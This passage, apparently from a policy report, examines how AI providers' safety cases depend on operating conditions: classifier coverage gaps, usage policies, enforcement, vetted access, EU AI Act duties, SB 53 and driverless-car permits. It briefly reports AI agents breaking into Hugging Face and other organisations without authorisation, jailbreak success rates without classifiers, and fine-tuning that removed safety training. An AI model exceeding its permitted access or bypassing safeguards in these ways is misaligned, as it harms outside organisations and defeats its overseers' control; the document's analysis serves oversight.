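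Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although the search could have missed some cases. Misuse was still possible, since Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

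The February risk report did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist.

### Drafting the condition

For the invented model, the limit might read: "Only people on the approved list may receive answers from this model through a route where the weapons classifier is not blocking." The other four parts could be as follows.

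- Duty holder: the provider, which names a manager with the authority to close any route.
- Check: every hour, an automatic system sends a harmless test request, which the classifier should block, through every route. It finds the routes from records of which machines and accounts can reach the model. A separate system compares the number of answers sent with the number the classifier checked.
- Response: if a test request gets through or the numbers differ, the provider closes the route within 15 minutes or switches its users to a weaker model that does not need the classifier. Staff then review everything the route has carried since its last successful check.
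- Change procedure: anyone who wants to open a route, alter the classifier or add a person to the approved list must first recalculate the expected number of successful requests. Someone outside their team has to approve the change, and every exemption has an end date.

The separate count is needed because, on Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting disabled the safeguard and also removed the evidence that it was off. Finding routes from machine records should help with platforms that nobody thought to list.

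With hourly tests and a 15-minute response, a gap lasts at most 75 minutes. A thousand harmful requests a month is about 1.4 an hour, so fewer than two would succeed during the gap even if all of them took the open route. If the gap lasted eleven months, 11,000 would succeed. The estimate assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate. Someone who found the gap could send hundreds in an hour, so the provider should also limit the number of requests from each account.

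The safety case must include harmful requests from people on the approved list, because that route is unprotected. The limit is 20 successful harmful requests a month, and the classifier's ordinary misses account for 10 of them. One malicious person who passes the vetting and sends five a month would use up half of the remaining 10.

The provider can't run all these checks if another company hosts the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Under that division, the host would run the test requests, and the provider would refuse to supply the model until it had seen the tests pass. Neither company could do anything about a stolen copy, which would run on the thief's own machines without a classifier.

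## Company usage policies and contracts as operating conditions

A provider can order its own staff to keep a classifier running on every route, but it has no such authority over a hospital or software company that uses its model. For these customers it relies on a usage policy, which they accept as part of a contract. Most rules in these policies forbid harmful uses, such as making weapons. A few protect something the provider's safety argument depends on, and these come closest to operating conditions.

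### Who is bound

Suppose a company builds Claude into scheduling software for hospitals, and a nurse types a question into it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including through another company's app, so it applies to the nurse, who has probably never seen it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* therefore also make the software company responsible for the nurse's use. Anthropic may suspend the company's access if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking the policy. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement likewise makes the customer responsible for everything its end users do.

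A usage policy gets its force from a contract, unlike a flap speed limit, which a pilot must obey without having agreed to it. Somebody who buys access from an unauthorised reseller may have no contract with the provider. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers some of the most capable models on Google's cloud. Under it, authorised resellers who sell to customers outside Google's standard terms must impose equivalent duties in their own contracts and let Google enforce those duties directly. This resembles the railway rule that a supplier must carry forward any condition it can't meet itself.

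The table adds Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4, a model whose weights people can download and run on their own machines.

| Company | Who is bound | Rule that protects a safeguard | What the company can check | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and their users | No bypassing guardrails without permission | Identity and use, but on other companies' clouds it sees prompts only for certain models | Warn, slow down, limit, suspend or end access |
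| OpenAI | Customers, who answer for their users | No circumventing safeguards | Activity on its service | Suspend one user or the whole customer |
| Google | Customers, and some resellers' customers | No bypassing safety features | Depends on the model and the contract | Ask for an explanation, then suspend or end access |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Whoever accepts the licence | No removing safety measures | Only what becomes public | End the licence and demand deletion |

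### Rules about purposes and rules about safeguards

Anthropic forbids its users from designing weapons, disrupting power grids or tracking people without their consent, among many other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain a similar list. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five providers and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. A project that one provider allows may therefore breach another's terms.

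Rules about users' purposes are weak operating conditions, because the users of most concern in a safety case are the least likely to obey them. The provider also can't see a user's purpose, since a toxicologist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a nerve agent. These rules are mainly useful because they give the provider clear grounds to cut off the poisoner once it has other evidence of harmful intent.

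All three companies have a rule against disabling safeguards, which supports the assumption that classifiers run on every route open to the public. This rule is easier to enforce because a breach often leaves traces, such as one account sending 40 rewordings of a question the classifier has already blocked.

If a safety case assumes that a filter is at its default level, the usage terms have to name that level. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited developers from bypassing the safety features but let them lower the safety settings where "necessary and appropriate". Google could review and approve applications with weaker settings. A developer who used Google's own control to turn a filter down had not bypassed anything, so the ban on bypassing did not keep filters at their default level.

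Anthropic's rules for machinery are closer to engineering requirements. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. Limits on quantities such as speed, force or temperature must be enforced "by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". Suppose Claude steers a warehouse robot that must stay below half a metre per second near people. A deployer that writes this limit only into the model's instructions breaks the policy, even if the robot never goes faster. The limit has to be in the motor controller, where a mistake by the model can't override it.

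This is a good rule, but it lets the deployer choose the speed and doesn't require them to send Anthropic a test result. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only after an accident.

Anthropic's rule on human review is harder to apply. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" certain recommendations, such as whether to refuse a loan, before anyone acts on them. A loan officer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a review that short is meaningful. A minimum time per case, or a requirement that the officer catch a certain share of planted errors, would give them something to measure.

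OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to train other models, on the grounds that training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. That reasoning is close to what a safety case would contain. But the rule covers only models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own. It could therefore miss a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI, and it would still apply to a harmless rival, so it seems to protect OpenAI's business at least as much as its safety argument.

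Contracts can also give customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers' costs if someone sues them claiming that a model's output infringed intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses this protection if it disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A company's lawyers may care more about losing this protection than about the usage policy. However, the clause covers only intellectual property claims, so it gives customers no reason to keep a weapons classifier on.

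### How a provider finds a breach

Enforcement can begin with an identity check. Anthropic's business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This information helps a provider link several accounts to one person or company.

Automated programs then scan the traffic for signs of misuse. These programs can't safely suspend accounts on their own, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. It flags 990 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the provider suspended every flagged account, most of the suspended users would be innocent. This may be why Anthropic tells users that running into a block is not by itself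 a violation.

Someone therefore has to read the flagged requests. At five minutes each, the 10,989 in this example would take about 916 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly six reviewers. Most could be false alarms, and reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real case may begin to skim.

How much a provider can read depends on the customer's contract. For its ordinary models, Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and have employees examine them. Customers that have signed a Cloud Master Agreement, presumably mostly larger organisations, are exempt from this logging by default. Such a customer might employ thousands of people, and a safety case that relies on Google's review could not cover them.

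Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic likewise normally has no access to what customers send to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The exception is "Covered Models", a category Anthropic defines. Anthropic may keep and review everything customers send to these models, even if it had promised a customer to keep nothing. According to Google's documentation, customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic for this purpose.

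Google logs all prompts and answers for certain advanced models from other companies. It says it keeps the logs for up to 30 days, although the addendum permits 60. Either period is enough to investigate a sudden burst of misuse. But if someone spread a harmful project evenly over three months, a 30-day log would contain only a third of it. To detect misuse this gradual, the provider would need to keep a summary of earlier warnings about each account after deleting the prompts.

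Outsiders could find some of the remaining gaps, but the rules that protect safeguards also discourage them from looking. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone tries to get around its guardrails. Muir and colleagues identify complications for security researchers in particular. A provider can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers could claim it too, but it could approve testers in advance and promise not to suspend them.

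### From a warning to a ban

Once staff have confirmed a breach, the companies can respond in several ways. Anthropic can warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Google may first ask a cloud customer for an explanation, and can suspend access if the customer doesn't fix the problem or the abuse is severe. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 let it ask a business to suspend one of its end users, and suspend the user itself if the business failed to act promptly. This protects the business's other users, since suspending a hospital software company over one nurse would cut off every hospital it serves.

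The provider can also act quickly. Anthropic must normally give a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before ending the contract, but it can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes someone is violating the policy. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, which gives it less reason to hesitate.

None of these clauses obliges the company to act. Anthropic "may" suspend a customer, whereas the operators of Millstone Unit 2 had to shut the reactor down when the water exceeded its temperature limit. A safety case that relies on suspension also needs a rule for the provider's staff that sets a deadline for reviewing a warning and names the person who must act on it.

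Banned users can also come back. According to The AI Brief, a news digest, OpenAI may respond to serious misuse by banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, some of which officials had to deny in public. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

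The bans took a tool away from people who were using it to deceive, and other companies learned from the investigation what to look for. But the articles and forgeries were already in circulation. The report also does not show what share of such campaigns OpenAI finds, because nobody can count the ones it missed. If a safety case assumes that no one uses the model for a large influence campaign, these bans are evidence that the assumption was false for a while. They better support the weaker assumption that OpenAI eventually finds and interrupts some campaigns.

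### Different answers from different interfaces

Some failures involve no misuse. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

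Anthropic explained that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a voter information service on the developer interface gets a less protected model than the one on Anthropic's public website, and may not know it. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards did little for these questions. Results described as "comparable" could also still differ in a way that matters. If the testers had asked 100 questions on each interface and a third of the answers were wrong, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points.

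A usage policy can't prevent this kind of failure, because it doesn't forbid asking where to vote. The provider would need to list which safeguards run on which interface, ask the same questions on each interface every week before an election, and tell deployers which protections they have to supply themselves.

### Access for vetted users

Providers come closest to issuing a licence when they release stronger capabilities only to people they have checked. If Anthropic's cyber safeguards repeatedly block a security firm from using Claude to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, the firm can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences, where a vaccine researcher may need answers that the biological classifiers would block.

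On Google's cloud, joining the cyber programme also brings closer monitoring. Ordinary use of recent Claude Opus models falls outside the addendum, but once a project turns on the adjusted access, Google logs every prompt and answer, and both Google and Anthropic can scan them. A US reactor's technical specifications similarly let it run with one pump out of service as long as staff make extra checks.

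Someone with the authority to bind the organisation must accept the addendum for each project before anyone can enable the models. The vetted user therefore has a known identity and a defined permission, has expressly accepted a condition, is monitored regularly and can lose access. Most of the railway conditions described earlier had fewer of these features.

The match is weaker for the "Cyber Permissive" version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google is allowed to log this version's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it has no right to have people read the logs of customers with a Cloud Master Agreement. Human review seems more important for a model that helps more readily with hacking, so the exemption is odd. Google may expect automated analysis to be enough, or it may have vetted these customers in some other way.

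Until October 2022, OpenAI required all its developers to get its approval before releasing an application, which was something like a licence. In November 2022, it also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later. Reviewing every application by hand would have been very difficult at the scale that followed.

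OpenAI now requires prior approval in narrower cases. Customers need approval for national security or law enforcement purposes, and the policy in force since 20 November 2026 also requires it of intermediaries that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to other rules, but these exceptions "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions".

The biggest difference from a nuclear licence is that the company granting access also sells it. The NRC does not earn more when it approves more reactors. A provider could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing its criteria and the number of applicants it turns down, or by letting an outside body check a sample of its decisions.

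### Weights that anyone can download

Meta's licence for Llama 4 has a usage policy too. Users may not apply the model to weapons or military purposes, or intentionally remove its safety measures. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

Meta's Llama licence has a duty holder, some specific prohibitions and a response to breach, but no way to check compliance, because Meta doesn't receive the prompts when a model runs on someone else's computer. People have published versions of Llama models with the refusals removed, and even if Meta persuades a website to take one down, thousands of copies may already exist elsewhere.

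In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Outsiders learned of the work from papers the researchers had published. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. But Meta could not switch off their copy, and suing Chinese military institutes under a Californian contract would have been much less effective.

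A licence can still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. But a developer that releases weights should assume in its safety case that some users will remove every safeguard. The argument then has to depend on what the model can't do, or on defences outside the model.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is also powerful enough to resist a supplier's terms. It awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

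The department argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a private company should not have a veto. It said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic held that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The first reason is a safety case assumption, because it concerns the conditions under which the model can be trusted to work. The second is a judgement about civil liberties, which an elected government has a stronger claim to decide.

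On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. Anthropic had also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review a separate designation made under another procurement law. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the separate designation while it considered the case. The department could therefore keep excluding Anthropic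 from its contracts, while other agencies could go on using Claude.

In both rulings, the judges considered whether the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully. They did not decide whether a supplier can enforce a usage restriction against the military, and the government remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

Anthropic held to its terms in that it never agreed to the two uses, but it lost the customer, and a competitor was ready to replace it. One company's refusal protects its own safety case, but it protects the public only if the replacement comes with similar limits.

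According to AI Engineering's *OpenAI Discloses Defense Contract Red Lines and Its Exit Strategy*, OpenAI said its contract with the defense department has three red lines, one of which rules out large-scale domestic surveillance. OpenAI also keeps full control of its safety systems and can end the contract if the department breaks it. Control of the safety systems may matter more than the written prohibitions, because a model can refuse a task however the customer reads the law. Outsiders can't tell how well this works on a classified network.

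The department also had a practical concern that a supplier able to cut off a customer within minutes could do so during a military operation, when lives depend on the system. A contract for this kind of work could require a notice period before any non-urgent suspension.

Anthropic's current usage policy still bans weapons development and battlefield management, but it lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The public policy therefore can't show what a particular agency may do, so a safety case that covers government use has to cite the contract.

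### Changing the terms and overlooking a breach

A nuclear licensee needs the regulator's approval to change its technical specifications, whereas Anthropic can change its commercial terms by giving 30 days' notice. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* clarified that the company's requirements for high-risk uses, such as human review, applied only when consumers saw the model's output. The current version of the usage policy has dropped that restriction, so the requirements also apply to a bank that uses Claude internally to decide on a loan. The latest change made the rules stricter, but Anthropic could reverse it in the same way.

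Companies need to change their usage policies quickly as people find new ways to misuse models, but a safety case can become outdated if it isn't revised along with the policy. The Millstone licence avoids this problem by naming the exact version of the specifications that applies. An AI safety case could likewise cite a dated version of the usage policy, and the provider could require its safety staff to redo the affected part of the argument before a new version takes effect.

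It is harder to be sure that a company will enforce its rules against a major customer than against a free user, whose suspension costs it almost nothing. Suspending a major customer might cost the company many millions of dollars and send the customer to a rival. Google's exemptions for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement may reflect reasonable demands for confidentiality, but they also show that some customers can obtain less scrutiny. To judge enforcement, it would be useful to know how many serious warnings concerned large customers and how long the company took to act on each. Published counts of banned accounts would be less useful, because a company could ban a million spammers and still choose to overlook one large customer.

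The provider can best answer these objections by building the limit into the service, so that it has less need to find and punish breaches. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a version of Claude without classifiers answered 86% of 10,000 prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were added. A usage policy is unlikely to have that large an effect on people who are trying to break it.

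The classifiers also apply the same test to large customers and free accounts, unless someone grants an exemption. The contract can supplement the classifiers by forbidding customers to bypass them, requiring customers to accept monitoring, and letting the provider stop the service if a customer breaks either rule. The provider can still switch the classifiers off unless a law requires it to keep them on.

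## Regulatory conditions on AI deployment

A law can bind both an AI provider and people who never signed a contract with it. Several laws now require AI companies to write down how people should use their products, but they differ in whether anyone has to follow those instructions. Some of the strictest duties have not taken effect yet.

### Instructions that deployers must follow

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has detailed rules for high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The provider of such a system has to define its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes the legal definition, which covers the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". In a safety case,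 this would be the deployment context.

The provider then writes instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing and the circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people, the human oversight the system needs and how often it needs maintenance.

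The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to take appropriate measures to ensure that it uses the system as instructed. The deployer must also assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The company has tested the software only on applications in German, so its instructions forbid any other language. They also require a trained recruiter to read every application the software rejects. A supermarket chain that buys the software has to follow both instructions, even if its contract doesn't mention them. The language rule sets a clear limit, the chain is responsible for following it, and the logs provide a way to check compliance.

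Article 26 provides a less complete response to a breach. The supermarket must suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. This helps when the provider's safety argument turns out to be wrong. If the supermarket starts ranking applications in Turkish, it is in breach and may have to pay a fine, but Article 26 contains no equivalent of an action statement.

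The provider also sets its own limits. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, it assesses its own compliance, so no regulator has to approve the instructions before the system goes on sale. A provider could write "use with appropriate oversight" and leave the supermarket to work out what that means. But the law requires instructions to be complete and clear, so an authority could object later.

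### When a deployer changes the purpose

If the supermarket instead used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would take over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* assigns those duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The supermarket would have to test and document the system and show that it meets the high-risk requirements, much as a carmaker that buys a chip has to check the chip maker's assumptions against its own car.

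The supermarket would need help, because it did not build the chatbot and probably knows little about how it fails. Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in a usage policy. The supermarket could then have all the duties but very little of the information it needs to meet them.

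That is reasonable if the chatbot's provider really wants to keep it out of hiring. But providers have a reason to add the sentence to every product, whatever they expect customers to do. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access needed. It is unclear how much this would help the supermarket if the chatbot company refused to be its supplier for this use.

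*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. An AI office assistant might book travel one day and sort job applications the next because an employee asked it to. Nobody has altered the software, and the supermarket's managers may not know that they have become responsible for a high-risk system.

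### The postponed dates

As of December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

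A system that goes on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The supermarket's software could stay exempt for years if its maker sells it in 2027 and does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The delay gives companies time to prepare, and a duty to follow instructions would achieve little if nobody knew what good instructions should contain. But the exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when a new one would be safer.

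### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document each model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

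A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to do this. Before releasing one of the most powerful models, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the company describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

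This last requirement in effect makes companies state the assumptions of their safety case. For instance, a company might write that its argument would no longer hold if customers could retrain the model. If a stated condition comes about, or the way people use the model changes enough to undermine the justification, the company must update its report. It must also generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

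The Code doesn't limit customers to the uses a company expects. Suppose a company expects customers to run up to 100 agents together, and one customer starts running 10,000. The company may have to redo its risk assessment, but the Code doesn't require the customer to stop in the meantime.

The Code is also voluntary. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western AI companies signed it, but Meta did not. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect, since following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The underlying duties apply to every provider, so Meta still has to assess its risks and show the Commission how it does so without the Code.

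Customers who modify a model can also take on these duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, discusses a threshold under which a customer becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger. The researchers who undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples used a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

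### What the Commission can order

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it.

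A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that a provider can be fined for blocking an evaluation even if the model turns out to be safe.

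The most promising power for safety cases is in the last paragraph of Article 93. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. For example, if a provider promised to keep its weapons classifier running on every route open to the public, the Commission could make that promise binding, and the provider could no longer drop it by rewriting its policy.

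The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office a similar power over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and specifies in more detail what happens afterwards. The Office can reopen a case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied wrong information. It can fine the company for the breach and add penalties for each day it continues. It must also publish the main content of its decision, so customers and researchers could see the condition and look for violations.

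The Commission can use these powers only when it suspects a problem. It can't require a list of conditions before every release, unlike the NRC, which sets conditions when it licenses a reactor. A commitment under Article 93 binds only the provider, which must still use contracts or technical controls to restrict its customers.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers may concern tests that went wrong. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by July 2026 the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's unauthorised access to other organisations.

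Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's first requests to leading developers cover, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

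Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. The Act's text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

There are good arguments on both sides. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. That duty would mean much less if everything before release were exempt. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulation, and the Anthropic tests, at least, were supposed to be simulations.

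The exemption may also be harder for a company to rely on when it tests a model it already sells, because the exemption concerns work done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which helps its case.

If the lawyers are right, the Act's conditions start when a model is released, which is too late for a model that can cause harm during a test. British nuclear operating rules cover tests as well as normal operation, because an accident releases just as much radioactivity in either case.

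### Publishing a restriction in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

Publishing a restriction on a model's use does not bind the developer's customers. If a developer states that nobody should connect its model to the controls of a power grid, and an electricity company does so anyway, SB 53 does not penalize the company. It also doesn't require the developer to look for such customers or cut them off, so the restriction's force depends on the developer's contract with the company.

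The law is stricter about a second document, the framework that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore make classifier coverage a legal duty by requiring it in its framework. A gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms could then break state law.

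But the company writes the framework and can change it without anyone's approval. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The maximum penalty is also small for the largest companies, at 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

When developers must keep their own promises, the wording of those promises also matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An engineer who thought high cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards would have made a different decision about the same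 model from one who thought long-range autonomy was also required.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

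The original ban would have been hard to apply because "unreasonable" does not set a number that a developer can test against. But it would have given a court grounds to stop a release, and the final version does not.

The federal government may also override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 binds companies unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. If Congress overrode it without replacing it, a company's framework would again be largely a voluntary promise in the United States.

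### Permits for driverless cars

Regulators of automated vehicles already attach operating conditions to systems that learn from data. They start from the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the maker designed the vehicle to drive itself.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally by itself, and the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it may do so. A company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

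Suppose an authorisation covers motorways in dry weather, and it starts to rain. The car must ask the person to take over and give them enough time to do so. Once that time runs out, the person loses the immunity, but the car must still deal safely with a person who hasn't responded. This works like an action statement with a completion time. The car detects that it is leaving its limits, which an electricity company's chatbot usually can't do.

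California goes further by requiring companies to build the limits into their cars. A company applying to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to deploy driverless cars must certify that it designed them to be incapable of driving themselves outside the approved domain. It needs the department's approval before it adds, for example, a new city to that domain.

Another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, controls paid rides. In June 2022 it let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 pm and 6 am. The cars could not exceed 30 miles an hour or operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke. Anyone could check most of these conditions with a clock and a map. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

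#### The Cruise suspension

A week after that expansion, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. This reduced the public's exposure while the department investigated, but let Cruise keep carrying some passengers.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over because its software had misjudged the collision as a side impact. It dragged her, trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres).

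The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended when the car stopped. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play it in full, but that internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned.

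The Cruise car was on an approved street at an approved time, so it met the conditions on place and circumstance. But the safety argument also depended on the assumption that after a collision the car would detect whether a person was underneath it. Nobody had written that assumption into the permit, and it would have been hard to think of beforehand. Cruise could fix the problem only by changing the software, which it did in a recall of 950 cars.

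The permit was still useful, because it let the department take the whole fleet off the road without first proving a breach of a particular limit. But the department took 22 days to do so, partly because it depended on the company to explain what had happened. A regulator of AI models would also depend on the provider's logs, so it would need a right to obtain them directly.

Language models are also harder to confine to permitted locations than cars, which can compare their position with a map. A model can't determine from a question about a drug dose whether it was sent from a hospital ward or a teenager's bedroom, so a condition on the place of use has to rely on accounts, contracts or controls in the deployer's software.

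### Agreeing on changes in advance

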